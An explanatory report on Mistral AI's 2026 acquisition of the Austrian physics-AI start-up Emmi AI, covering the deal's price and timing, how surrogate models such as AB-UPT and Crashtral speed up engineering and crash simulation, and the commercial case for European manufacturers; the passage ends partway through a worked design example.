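# Mistral's May 2026 purchase of Emmi AI as European industrial and sovereignty strategy

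## The deal and the two companies

In May 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, agreed to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up with a little over 30 staff. Emmi trains AI models to predict physical behaviour, such as how air flows over a car body, how heat spreads through a component, or how a metal part deforms under load. Engineers normally get these predictions from simulation software, which can take hours or days for a single design. Both companies call Emmi's approach physics AI. They did not publish a price. The purchase was Mistral's second, after the cloud start-up Koyeb in February 2026, and was much larger according to reported figures.

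### Mistral in May 2026

Arthur Mensch (chief executive), Guillaume Lample (chief science officer) and Timothée Lacroix (chief technology officer) founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September and became known for its open weights. A trained language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can only sell access, with customers sending text to its servers and getting text back. If it releases the weights, others can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data. A manufacturer can then keep its design files on site, and no supplier can switch the model off remotely. Officials and journalists often call such models "open source", but the term is loose, because people who have the weights without the training data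 and code can use and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it.

By the time of the deal, Mistral sold much more than models. An AI service depends on a stack of layers: chips, data centres, system software, models, applications, and the staff who deploy it all for clients. Mistral began with models, in the middle of the stack, and expanded in both directions. Its published timeline lists Mistral Compute, a computing service, in June 2025; Studio, a product for building and running applications, in October 2025; and Forge, a product for training custom models, in March 2026. The same page lists banks, software firms and public bodies as customers, along with a few manufacturers, including the carmaker Stellantis and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print computer chips.

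In most of these layers Mistral competes with the hyperscalers, the large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) that rent out computing power from their own data centres and also sell AI models. Mistral's pitch is that it gives customers more control. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, a funding announcement from September 2026, it promised that customers would never be "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". This is a sales claim, and a customer that took its models, computing and engineers all from Mistral would also depend on a single vendor, although it could keep the open models if it left.

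Investors had last valued Mistral in September 2025, when it raised €1.7 billion at €11.7 billion. *Technology M&A 2026*, a legal guide from Chambers and Partners, puts the valuation at "nearly EUR12 billion". Mistral had about a thousand employees.

### Emmi AI

Emmi was much younger than Mistral. *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026), a notice from the state investment agency Invest in Austria, dates Emmi's founding to December 2024, 17 months before the sale. The company is named after Emmy Noether, the mathematician who linked the conservation laws of physics to symmetry.

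Johannes Brandstetter, one of the three founders, supplied the science. He studied physics in Vienna and took a doctorate in high-energy physics at CERN, according to *European AI hub*, an article on the Italian trade site Startupbusiness based on a report by the Austrian broadcaster ORF. He then worked at the University of Amsterdam and at Microsoft Research, where he was one of the architects of Aurora, a large AI model for weather forecasting. In 2023 the AI researcher Sepp Hochreiter brought him back to Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz. Emmi AI says it applies the same principles as Aurora to industrial engineering. Dennis Just, who had founded companies before, became chief executive, and Miks Mikelsons, a Latvian, ran operations.

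JKU's rector calls Emmi a spin-off of the university, while Tech.eu's *Austria’s Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations* (2025) traces it to the simulation group at NXAI, an Austrian industrial AI lab. The accounts are compatible, since Hochreiter co-founded NXAI, and Invest in Austria names both institutions. NXAI was the one that mattered in the sale because it owned part of Emmi. CEE Legal Matters' *Dorda and Oberhammer Advise on Emmi AI's EUR 15 Million Seed Financing* lists it as a shareholder, and it had two law firms of its own on the selling side when Mistral bought the company.

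The other outside owners invested in April 2025 through Emmi's seed round, the term for a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. Four venture funds (3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH) led the round, which raised €15 million. Emmi and its law firm, DORDA, describe it as the largest seed round ever for an Austrian start-up. Some reports of the acquisition instead called it Austria's largest funding round of 2025, which is a different claim. Emmi lists no later funding round before its sale 13 months later.

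Emmi says it won its first contracts with large companies in early 2025 and that engineering teams at Fortune 500 firms use its models, but it does not name these customers and has published no revenue. Its research is easier to check from outside. In June 2025 it presented AB-UPT, a model for simulating fluid flow at industrial scale, and in September it released the code of NeuralDEM, a model of how powders and grains move through industrial equipment. Emmi AI put its staff at "30+", spread over eight locations, while Invest in Austria put the number at around 35.

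### Place, dates and closing

Emmi is based in Linz, although several reports of the deal put it in Vienna. Its fact sheet lists Linz as the headquarters, its lawyers describe Emmi AI GmbH as a Linz company, and Mistral promised to open an office in the city. The reports that put Emmi in Vienna include Marchandon and Howcroft's Reuters story from the day of the announcement and The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026), which relied on Reuters.

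Sources also differ on the date of the announcement, including Mistral's own posts. The companies announced the deal on Tuesday 19 May 2026. Emmi AI (2026) published its notice that day, and Latvia's state investment agency posted the press release as *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (LIAA, 2026). Mistral's blog post, *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (Mistral AI, 2026), is dated 23 May and places the agreement in "this week". Five days later, *AI Now Summit 2026* (Mistral AI, 2026), a summary of product launches, gave the announcement date as 22 May. The contemporaneous documents establish 19 May as the correct date.

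The release describes a "definitive agreement to acquire" Emmi, which means that the parties had signed a binding contract. Ownership passes later, at closing, once the parties have met any conditions in the contract. Much of the press nevertheless wrote that Mistral "has acquired" the company. DORDA, which advised Emmi and its founders on the sale, wrote that the team would move to Mistral "upon closing of the transaction", so the deal had not closed when the firm published its notice. The companies said that the team would join in May, which, together with DORDA's notice, implies that the parties expected to close within 12 days of the announcement. That would be quick. Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria's Emmi AI* gives a vaguer date for the team's move, "later this year", which it attributes to Mistral.

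The parties had signed by 19 May and probably closed the deal in the following weeks, though none of the announcements gives a closing date. Later evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the deal was completed. On 27 May Mistral introduced physics AI as a field of its own research, and at its summit the next day it launched a product line for industrial engineering and referred to "our acquisition of Emmi". By late summer the job board of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture firm that holds shares in Mistral, carried Mistral advertisements for scientists to work on physics models, with Linz among the possible locations. An Austrian economy ministry press release, APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026), gives a different impression. It covers a visit to Emmi by the minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, on 22 July and presents Emmi as a Linz deep-tech company under its own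 name, with Brandstetter as its co-founder and chief scientist. It mentions Mistral only as a European company that relies on Austrian research and strengthens it. The release is weak evidence of a delay, because ministers often visit local firms and a subsidiary can keep its name for years.

Emmi's founders and the whole team were to join two parts of Mistral: Science, which does research, and Applied AI, whose engineers help clients adapt models and put them into use. Brandstetter became vice president for AI for Science, while Just and Mikelsons took charge of client relations. Linz became an official Mistral office, alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore, and Brandstetter expected the workforce to grow from 30 to 50. The new jobs will probably not all be in Linz, since the same posts are advertised in Paris and Amsterdam. Emmi's staff were already spread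 across Austria, Germany and Lithuania.

### The price

Neither company has given a figure for the price. The most specific report, French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*, cites unnamed sources who put it close to €300 million in cash and stock. The plus sign in the headline and "close to" in the text show that the outlet did not treat the figure as exact. Other accounts are vaguer but compatible with it. Invest in Austria heard from insiders that the price was in the hundreds of millions. Startupbusiness reported a rumour of the same size, with most of the payment in shares. Advantage Austria, the country's trade agency, reported a nine-figure sum in *Mistral AI is taking over Emmi AI*. It also said that there were "almost certainly higher offers", which Emmi passed over because it wanted a European partner, but it named no other bidder. These reports may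 well rely on the same few people, so their agreement should not count as four separate confirmations.

If €300 million is about right, the deal was worth 20 times what Emmi had raised in its seed round, about €8.6 million for each of its 35 people, and about 2.6% of Mistral's valuation at the time.

The first of these ratios compares the price of the whole company with the cash invested in it, which is different from the investors' return. The return depends on what share of Emmi the €15 million bought, and that is not public. If it bought a quarter, the seed investors would have received €75 million, five times their money. The price per employee is not far from Mistral's own valuation, which works out at under €12 million for each of its roughly 1,000 employees. The price also covered models, code, data and contracts. Without Emmi's revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of it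 was for a business and how much for a research team.

Payment in stock makes all three ratios less certain. Mistral is a private company, so its shares have no market price, and the "€300 million" depends on the value the parties agreed to give them. For example, the sellers might have taken €120 million in cash and €180 million in shares, priced at the September 2025 valuation. A year after that valuation, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion investment that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, or more than €18 billion before the new money. Leaving aside any shares issued in between, the sellers' stock would then have been worth about €277 million and the whole package nearly €400 million, about a third more than the original price, even if nothing had changed at Emmi. A fall in Mistral's valuation would have reduced the price in the same way. Buyers also often hand founders their shares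 in instalments, on condition that they stay. If Mistral did so here, part of the reported price is pay for future work.

So the ratios cannot show whether Mistral overpaid, but they do indicate that it committed a few per cent of its value. That is a lot to pay for a company as young as Emmi, which was 17 months old, but Mistral could lose the money without endangering itself.

### What the companies said the deal was for

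In the press release, Mensch said the purchase would make Mistral the "partner of choice" for companies that build aircraft, cars and chips, and would give them one integrated platform for research and development. Lample said Mistral would build "the first comprehensive AI stack fueled by Physics AI", able to run simulations in real time and to support digital twins, which are running computer models of a particular machine or plant that take in data from the real one. Brandstetter described the deal as part of the wider use of AI in science. He listed problems Emmi had worked on, from stabilising power grids to injection moulding and car safety tests, and looked ahead to the design of new aircraft, vehicles and chips. He also told the Austrian press that Mistral meant to become the first major AI laboratory devoted to production and engineering.

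The version of the release that LIAA posted also mentions AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. Mistral was already working to let agents operate a firm's existing engineering software, and it expected Emmi to add expertise there. Mistral's blog post of 23 May repeats this and adds a motive that the release leaves out. The company expected the deal to advance its research by "leveraging unique industrial data". Mistral also told Reuters that it thought the field was open because the AI industry had overlooked engineering and manufacturing, and because it expected purpose-built models trained on a client's own data to outperform general off-the-shelf ones.

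The European argument for the deal came mostly from outside the three executives' statements, none of which mentions Europe, the United States or China. In its notice, Emmi called the deal a major step in "Europe's industrial AI ambitions", and Hattmannsdorfer said that Europe needed such expertise to become less reliant on the United States and China. Politicians had their own reasons to make this argument, since a French company was buying a promising Austrian one.

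Observers have read the deal in three ways. Some see sensible commercial specialisation, because European manufacturers have hard engineering problems and money to spend, and physics models give Mistral something to sell them beyond a general chatbot. Others see a step towards technological sovereignty, the ability of a state, region or firm to use a technology that no foreign party can withdraw, inspect or control. Sceptics say that Mistral set out to rival OpenAI, fell behind and retreated to a smaller field. The Next Web praised the same narrowing of focus that sceptics call a retreat, describing Mistral as taking up areas it could plausibly own in Europe "while leaving the broader frontier-foundation-model race to OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google".

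## How AI models shorten engineering simulation

All three readings assume that models like Emmi's can take over a useful share of the work engineers now do with conventional simulation software. Engineers call this software a solver because it calculates physical behaviour by solving equations numerically, and Emmi's business depends on that process being slow.

### A conventional simulation, step by step

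To find the air resistance of a new car body, an engineer starts with the geometry, a computer-aided design (CAD) file that describes the car's surfaces. Meshing software then divides the space around the car into millions of small cells, which are smallest where the flow changes fastest, such as close to the body and in the wake. The engineer also sets the boundary conditions, which include the speed of the oncoming air and the rotation of the wheels.

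The solver then applies the governing equations to every cell. For air at road speeds these are the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT*, write as:

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u + μ∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the air, p its pressure, μ its viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation gives how fast the velocity changes at each point. Moving air carries its own motion along, internal friction smooths out differences in speed, and air accelerates from high pressure towards low. Under the second equation, as much air leaves each cell as enters it. Every cell depends on its neighbours, so the solver has to work through the whole mesh repeatedly.

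The result is a pressure and a velocity for every cell. Adding up pressure and friction over the car's surface gives the force on it. To compare cars of different sizes, engineers convert the part of the force that holds the car back, F, into a drag coefficient, C = 2F/(ρv²A), where ρ is the density of the air, v its speed and A a reference area.

Turbulence accounts for most of the cost of simulating airflow. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, down to a scale at which friction turns their energy into heat. No carmaker can afford a mesh fine enough to capture them all, so solvers approximate. The cheaper methods average the turbulence out, while the more expensive ones compute the large eddies and estimate the small ones. Alkin and colleagues describe a hybrid of the two as the most faithful method in routine use in the car industry. The public dataset DrivAerML contains hybrid simulations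 of 484 variants of a car, on meshes of about 140 million cells. Alkin and colleagues put the cost of these simulations at $1 million at Amazon's list price of $3 per machine-hour, or about $2,000 and 690 machine-hours per variant.

In a crash simulation, the mesh covers the car itself and consists largely of small, flat elements of sheet metal, joined at their corners (the nodes) and by models of welds, bolts and glue. The solver calculates the forces on each node, moves the node a tiny distance and repeats. Each time step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5 kilometres a second, so an element 5 millimetres wide limits the step to a millionth of a second, and a crash that lasts a tenth of a second takes 100,000 steps. Halving the width of the elements quadruples their number and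 doubles the number of steps, so the simulation takes eight times as much computation.

The solver must also keep checking which surfaces have touched. Dotson (2026) explains in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* that metal buckles, folds, collides with other metal and breaks within a fraction of a second, and each event can change what happens elsewhere in the car. Mistral says a full-vehicle run takes several hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. A new car goes through thousands of small design changes, so engineers cannot simulate them all.

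### Training a surrogate

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to imitate the solver. Developers run the solver on many designs and store each design with its result. The network takes in a design's geometry, usually as a cloud of points, and conditions such as a wing's speed or angle, then predicts the pressure, velocity or deformation at each point. A training program compares the prediction with the solver's answer and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times.

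The developers test the trained model on designs they kept out of training. In *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025) trained on 80% of their simulations, used 10% to check progress and saved the last 10% for the final test.

Once trained, the network produces the whole field in one pass, without stepping through the equations. In its introduction to physics AI, Mistral (2026) says this takes seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU). It also says that such a model is not a language model trained on simulation data, and that engineers should keep using solvers for verification and unusual cases.

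Researchers usually report a relative error. The common version, relative L2, squares the error at every point, adds up the squares and takes the root, then divides by the same sum for the true values:

relative L2 error = √Σ(y − ŷ)² / √Σy²

Here y is the solver's value and ŷ is the prediction. This measure can make a model look more accurate than it is. For sport utility vehicles (SUVs), Alkin, Kurle and colleagues report a surface-pressure error of 0.0064% on the similar L1 measure, which uses absolute differences instead of squares. Their average error is about 6.5 pascals, which is 0.0064% of atmospheric pressure (roughly 101,000 pascals), so they evidently divided by the full air pressure, most of which has nothing to do with the car. At the simulated speed of 30 metres a second, the pressure on the car's nose rises by about 540 pascals, and 6.5 pascals is 1.2% of that. This is still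 a good result, but it is nearly 200 times the published percentage.

Engineers often care more about the total force than about the value at each point, and surrogates tend to predict the total better, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the same study, predictions for aircraft wings were off by about 13% for surface friction and 10% for air velocity, but never by more than 2% for drag and lift.

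All these figures measure how far the surrogate's predictions are from the solver's. If the solver's turbulence or material model is wrong, a surrogate that matches the solver perfectly will have the same error.

### Emmi's published models

Emmi's method is older than the company. *Universal Physics Transformers* (2024), by Alkin, Fürst and colleagues including Brandstetter, proposed a single network design intended for many kinds of simulation. Until then, researchers had mostly used one type of network for particles and another for fluids on a grid. The new design compresses the state of the system into a short list of numbers, calculates how that list changes over time, and expands it again at whatever points the user asks about.

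*NeuralDEM* (2024) extended the approach to powders and grains, which conventional software simulates by tracking every particle. The tests covered hoppers, the funnels that feed material into a machine, and fluidised-bed reactors, in which rising gas keeps the grains in motion. The largest model simulated 500,000 particles and 160,000 fluid cells over 28 seconds of reactor operation. It was an early demonstration, and the meshes in DrivAerML have almost 900 times as many cells as its fluid mesh.

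AB-UPT, from 2025, closed that gap. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Transformers rely on attention, in which every point draws information from every other point. N points require N² comparisons, or about 20 quadrillion for a mesh of 142 million cells.

AB-UPT avoids this by picking a small random set of anchor points, typically 16,000. Every point, including the anchors, receives information only from the anchors. This reduces the number of comparisons to N times 16,000, almost 9,000 times fewer. When Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues added anchors to a plain transformer, the time to predict a full mesh fell from 163 seconds to 2.6, with no loss of accuracy.

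The anchors work because a network does not need a fine mesh the way a solver does. A solver becomes unstable or inaccurate if its cells are too coarse, but the networks' accuracy stopped improving after a fairly small number of input points. "Branched" in the model's name refers to its three parts, one each for processing the car's shape, predicting conditions on its surface and predicting the flow around it. The parts exchange information as they run.

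Alkin and colleagues tested AB-UPT on three public sets of car simulations. The table gives its relative L2 errors, including those for vorticity, the local spin of the air.

| Dataset | Solver runs | Points around the car | Surface pressure | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet-Car | 889 | 29,000 | 4.8% | 1.2% | not in the data |
| AhmedML | 500 | 21 million | 3.0% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
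| DrivAerML | 484 | 142 million | 3.8% | 5.9% | 35.1% |
| DrivAerML, without the solver's mesh | 484 | 142 million | 4.1% | 6.6% | 76.5% |

AB-UPT had the lowest error of nine models on every measure, though often by a small margin. On DrivAerML, a plain transformer had a surface-pressure error of 4.4%. These figures come from Emmi's researchers. An outside group re-evaluated AB-UPT in *CarBench* (2025) and verified the reported performance, but used its own benchmark rather than the datasets in the table.

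The last row matters for industry because a model that works directly from a CAD file avoids meshing, which takes time and expertise. Alkin and colleagues call the loss of accuracy fairly small, which is true of pressure and velocity. The vorticity error more than doubles, however, so an engineer studying the wake in detail would still need the solver.

Training took less than a day on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. For the SUVs, the model predicted values for a 45-million-cell mesh in 34 seconds. For wings, it calculated drag and lift from a simple surface mesh in 0.6 seconds. These predictions are many thousands of times faster than a DrivAerML run, which takes 690 machine-hours, but the comparison leaves out the computing time needed to produce the training data.

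Emmi markets its products as large engineering models, though "large" describes the simulations better than the networks. The standard AB-UPT model in the SUV study had only about 11 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in Mistral 7B.

Speed also makes digital twins possible. A twin has to predict faster than the real machine changes, which a solver that takes hours cannot do. Mistral proposes feeding live sensor data into physics models to warn of failures and test new settings for a turbine or power grid without stopping it. There is less published evidence for this than for design work. AB-UPT predicts from a design and does not use sensor readings. NeuralDEM is closer to this use because it simulates a running industrial process.

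### When a surrogate pays

A surrogate takes a lot of computing before it can evaluate any designs. Suppose a firm uses 1,000 solver runs to generate training data and the computing equivalent of 200 more to train the surrogate. It then rechecks 5% of the surrogate's designs with the solver. If running the surrogate takes almost no computing, N designs require the equivalent of 1,200 + 0.05N solver runs, compared with N using the solver alone. The two are equal when N = 1,200/0.95, or about 1,263 designs.

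These are round numbers, not any firm's accounts, and the answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Up-front cost, in solver runs | Designs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 1,200 | 1,263 |
| Engineers recheck half of all designs | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| The firm already has the 1,000 runs from earlier projects | 200 | 211 |
| Four car models share a surrogate, at 120 extra for each after the first | 1,560 | 1,642 in total, or 411 per model |

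Large carmakers would pass these thresholds quickly. BMW, a Mistral client, runs thousands of virtual crashes a week, according to Just Auto's *BMW joins forces with Mistral AI on crash simulation*, and has an archive of past ones. A parts supplier that simulates 200 designs a year would need more than six years to reach the threshold in the first row.

An allowance of 200 runs for training is generous for aerodynamics, because a day on one GPU costs less than a single DrivAerML run. Engineers' salaries would add to the training cost. Data is the main expense, and firms may need fewer than 1,000 runs. In the wing study, the model still predicted lift accurately after training on only 56 simulations, though its errors grew steadily as the amount of training data fell.

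The calculation counts only designs that the firm would otherwise have simulated. If an engineer used to run 300 variants and now screens 5,000, the extra 4,700 do not count as saved solver runs. Their benefit is a better car, which is harder to price. The firm also has to wait for its training runs to finish before it gets any predictions.

Reusing an AI model across car models cuts the cost most, and reusing it across clients could cut it further. But no carmaker wants its unreleased designs in a model that its rivals can use. A supplier can instead train a general model on public vehicle designs and let each client adapt a private copy, as Mistral did with its first physics model.

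### Crashtral

Mistral launched Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, on 3 December 2026, less than seven months after announcing the Emmi deal. The model predicts how a whole vehicle deforms when it hits a wall head-on. Brandstetter presented it with Neil Ashton, who led the work on DrivAerML and is now a Mistral vice president.

Crashtral's training data came from ten public vehicle models provided by the US road-safety agency NHTSA and the American research centre CCSA. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Mistral simulated 55,049 crashes with the open-source solver OpenRadioss and used 39,824 of them, covering eight vehicles, for the main training. This is far more than researchers had before. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026) describes an open dataset from May 2026 with 825 full-vehicle crashes and about 14,000 crashes of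 single bumper beams.

Mistral could run so many simulations because each needed little computing time. The whole set took about 12 million core-hours, or 218 per crash, whereas a ten-hour run on 500 cores takes 5,000. The meshes had 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, while production meshes can have more than 20 million. At the Amazon rate for a 96-core machine in the AB-UPT paper, the data would have cost about $375,000, so a well-funded rival could generate as much.

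Crashtral uses a new architecture called Armadillo. Like AB-UPT, it does the most compute-intensive calculation on a small set of units. It groups neighbouring elements into patches of at most 128, so a million elements become about 10,000 units. Each weld, bolt and glued joint gets its own unit, linked to the patches it holds together. The model first moves each part of the car as a rigid block, then bends the patches, and finally corrects individual nodes.

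It can also predict any moment of the crash directly. Many earlier models predicted one short step at a time and used each prediction as the input for the next. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) notes that small errors can build up quickly this way. Its model, trained to resist this problem, predicted displacement well, velocity less well and acceleration worst.

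Crashtral has some of the same weakness. *Mistral Crashtral* (Schock, 2026) reports that in Mistral's results for 873 pickup crashes, the error was 0.36% for the vehicle's change in speed but 5.65% for its peak deceleration, which matters more to the people inside. The best rival model had errors of 0.45% and 7.37%. For the occupant load criterion, which estimates the deceleration of a passenger held by a seat belt, Crashtral's error was 0.70% and the rival's was 0.82%.

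In a test on one pickup, the largest version of the new architecture misplaced points on the vehicle by 7.1 millimetres on average, against 8.5 for the best rival. The smallest version, with 29 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, had an error of 7.8 millimetres, so size helped only a little here. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports Mistral's stronger claim, that one model trained on all eight vehicles beat models trained on a single vehicle. Razzaq notes that this result does depend on scale.

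Crashtral cannot yet simulate a new car accurately without further training, though it does reduce the data that a new car requires. On a pickup missing from its training data, its error was 106 millimetres, too large for most engineering purposes. After further training on 100 crashes of that pickup, the error fell to 16.9 millimetres. That may be accurate enough to rank variants by how far the front end crumples, but perhaps not to judge whether a pedal will reach the driver's foot.

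For an unfamiliar truck, Crashtral needed 44 simulations to reach a target accuracy, compared with 108 for the best single-vehicle model. If training adds a fifth to the cost of the simulations and engineers recheck 5% of designs, as in the illustration above, Crashtral breaks even after about 56 designs and the single-vehicle model after about 136. This excludes Mistral's fee, which has not been announced. On meshes ten times finer than those in its main training, Crashtral reached an error of about 3% with one-eighteenth of the simulations that a new model would need. This may be its most useful result for carmakers, since their meshes are also finer.

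Mistral advertises predictions "in seconds". Razzaq reports that predicting a single moment of a crash on a 20-million-node mesh takes nine seconds on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. At one frame every five milliseconds, predicting a crash that lasts a tenth of a second would take about three minutes, still far less time than a solver needs.

Crashtral is available as an early preview to customers and partners, including Stellantis, which is testing it on its own crash data. Mistral also offers an online demonstration. It plans to release the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet download the model and check these figures. Schock, Faisal and Dotson do not name a licence in their reports. The terms will matter because open weights do not necessarily permit commercial use. The SUV and wing simulations in the AB-UPT study, for example, are free to download,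 but their licence excludes commercial use.

### Could it save a year?

Brandstetter told Dotson that crash simulation takes up roughly 30% of the time between a car's initial design and production, and that faster simulation could cut development from three years to two.

The two figures are inconsistent if both refer to the same three years. Thirty per cent of 36 months is 10.8 months, so even instant crash simulation could not save 12 months. A surrogate that removed nine-tenths of the simulation time, leaving the rest for solver checks, would save 9.7 months.

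The two periods in Dotson's article may not be the same. One is the time from initial design to production and the other is a typical development cycle, which could start or end at different points. For the year saved to come entirely from crash simulation, the time from initial design to production would have to be at least 40 months, or about 44 if a tenth of the simulation time remained.

Even 9.7 months is probably too high. Carmakers do much of their other work, such as aerodynamics, electronics and factory planning, while crash simulations run, so faster simulation shortens the project only where other teams are waiting for the results. But a surrogate could save time outside the 30% if it helped engineers find a weak structure early and avoid a late redesign. Brandstetter may have had this in mind, but he gave no figure for it. A saving of some months is plausible, while a full year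 is still a vendor's estimate, not a result from a completed car project.

### Where the models fall short

Surrogates do worst on designs unlike those in their training data, and even a variant of a familiar vehicle can be different enough to cause errors. In the SUV study, most of the estate-shaped cars had strong downforce, and the model made its largest lift errors on the few that did not. The wing model had trained on meshes that the solver had refined around shock waves, so the spacing of the points indicated where the shocks were. Its accuracy fell sharply when Alkin and colleagues supplied the plain mesh that an engineer would have at the start of a project. Retraining with plain meshes as the input solved the problem, but a firm that tested only on refined meshes would have missed it.

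Crashtral's data also covers only one kind of crash, a full-width impact with a rigid wall at 56.3 kilometres an hour. The model accepts impact speed as an input but was trained on only one speed, so there is no reason to trust it at others. Mistral plans to add side and rear impacts. Other groups have already begun work on side impacts. *BAT-NO* (2026), a paper on crash models for vehicle components, cites work on cars that hit a pole sideways.

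Contact and fracture are difficult for a different reason. Most of a car's structure responds gradually to a small design change, but the same change can determine whether a weld tears or which way a beam folds. Networks that minimise average error tend to smooth over such sudden changes. An average error of 7 millimetres across a whole vehicle can also hide a much larger error at one fold. In the 2025 crash study, errors were concentrated where the deformation changed most sharply. Crashtral predicts displacement, stress and permanent strain. Razzaq mentions no separate prediction of whether a part has torn, although high strain would be a warning.

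For these reasons, surrogates do not replace the tests that decide whether a car is safe. Schock points out that vehicle approval and European safety ratings still rely on physical crash tests, and Mistral itself presents Crashtral as a way to choose which designs to simulate fully and then build. Elrefaie notes, however, that simulation increasingly supports virtual testing. If regulators accept more simulated evidence, they will probably ask for solver results first, because engineers can trace those back to equations and material data.

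Mistral also plans to use these models well beyond cars. In May the company wrote that the same class of model, retrained on the relevant physics, would transfer from aircraft to chips and power stations. Brandstetter was more careful in December, telling Dotson that a model that works for crashes may not suit semiconductor or aerospace design. Both statements can be true, because a method can transfer even when a trained model does not. Emmi's experiments support his caution. Training on estates and fastbacks together improved the results for both, but combining wings at two flight speeds did not help, and combining full-size cars with quarter-scale versions made training unstable. Mistral can therefore spread the cost of a crash model over many carmakers, but it will probably have to pay for new data and training in each new field.

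## The commercial case: a broader service for European manufacturers

Physics models cost money to build in each new field, so the purchase makes business sense only if manufacturers will pay well for them. Mistral argues that they will, and its argument starts with data. A language model learns mostly from public text, and little public text describes how a particular gearbox fails or why an engineer moved a weld. Manufacturers keep that knowledge in fault logs, test reports and archives of old simulations.

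BMW, for example, has more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of archived crash simulations, according to Fischer in the company's press release, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*. BMW reports running "thousands" of simulations a week. Even at 2,000 a week, the low end of that figure, it would need only 28 weeks to simulate as many crashes as Mistral did for Crashtral.

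Few owners of such data will send it to an outside server. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told the Dutch financial daily FD in *ASML CEO* that his company would "never allow our data and that of our customers to leave ASML". He expected AI models to become much alike in the long run and wanted a partner that would adapt its model to ASML's needs. If he is right, the adaptation will be worth more than the model. *La Machine #91*, a French Tech Journal newsletter from September 2026, notes that the price of AI-generated text has already reached record lows, partly because of open Chinese models.

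Simulation is more attractive to sell because it is scarce. According to Mistral, computing capacity, solver licences and specialist staff all limit how many simulations a firm can run, so many teams settle for a good-enough design. The same limits apply to simulating the moulds and dies that shape a part, where a faster prediction could reveal a defect before anyone cuts the tool.

A supplier that combines language models, physics models and its own engineers can also base its fee on what the client gains instead of the amount of text processed. At the Amazon rate used earlier, a ten-hour crash run on 500 cores costs about $156, so 2,000 runs a week cost about $16 million a year. A surrogate that replaced half of them would save $8 million in computing, and Mistral could charge only part of that. But if a car model earns €300 million a year, launching it a month earlier is worth up to €25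 million. The public announcements of Mistral's industrial agreements do not mention fees tied to results, so this is a possible source of income rather than a known one.

### What a client could buy before and after

Mistral already had a substantial offering for industry before it bought Emmi. Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack*, an analysis by a firm that researches private companies, describes a business built on annual licences and private installations. Clients download a ready-made software package and run it on their own clusters, typically with four or more high-end NVIDIA processors. They could also rent computing from Mistral, train a custom model with Forge and hire Mistral's engineers to help, but they could not buy a physics model because Mistral had not released one.

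| What the client wants | Before the Emmi deal | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from manuals, logs and reports | Language models, on the client's own machines if it wishes | The same, with newer models |
| A model trained on its own data | Forge, since March 2026 | Forge, with tuning of Crashtral to follow the release of its weights |
| Fast predictions of airflow, heat or deformation | No released model | Physics AI projects, and a preview of Crashtral for frontal crashes |
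| Agents that operate engineering software | In development | In development, with public tests planned |
| A digital twin that obeys physics | No released physics model to build one on | On offer, with supporting research under way in Munich |
| Robots that find their own way | No released model | A first navigation model, since July 2026 |

Mistral AI combined most of this into Mistral for Industrial Engineering on 28 May 2026, nine days after it announced the purchase. The robot model came later. *Mistral Robotics model puts France's industrial AI push in focus* (Wang, 2026) treats it as an extension of the same push into factories.

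So Emmi added one layer to an existing service, although it is the layer closest to the engineers' most expensive work. That layer is still limited, because Crashtral, the only physics foundation model Mistral has announced, covers one kind of crash. A client that wants to predict heat in a battery or strain in a turbine blade in practice has to commission a project.

### One design task, from request to solver

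A carmaker might want to cut three kilograms from the front structure of a new car without making a frontal crash more dangerous. Mistral plans for engineers to "define the intent and verify outcomes" while the software does the work in between. The following example uses Crashtral's published figures to show how the task might go.

1. The carmaker simulates 100 variants of the new car with its own solver, and Mistral's engineers use the results to tune the surrogate. With room for 20 ten-hour runs at once, the simulations take 50 hours.
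2. An engineer types in the goal and the limits, such as the highest acceptable deceleration and the parts that must not change. An agent, built on a language model, turns these into quantities it can vary, including the thickness of each panel and the position of each reinforcement.
3. The agent operates the client's design software to produce 5,000 variants. It can often do this by stretching an existing mesh, which avoids building a new one each time.
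4. The surrogate predicts the crash for every variant. At three minutes each, this takes 250 hours on one graphics processor or five hours on 50.
5. A search program discards any variant that another one beats on both weight and safety. It ranks the rest, and the agent sends the best 20 to the client's solver, which needs ten more hours.
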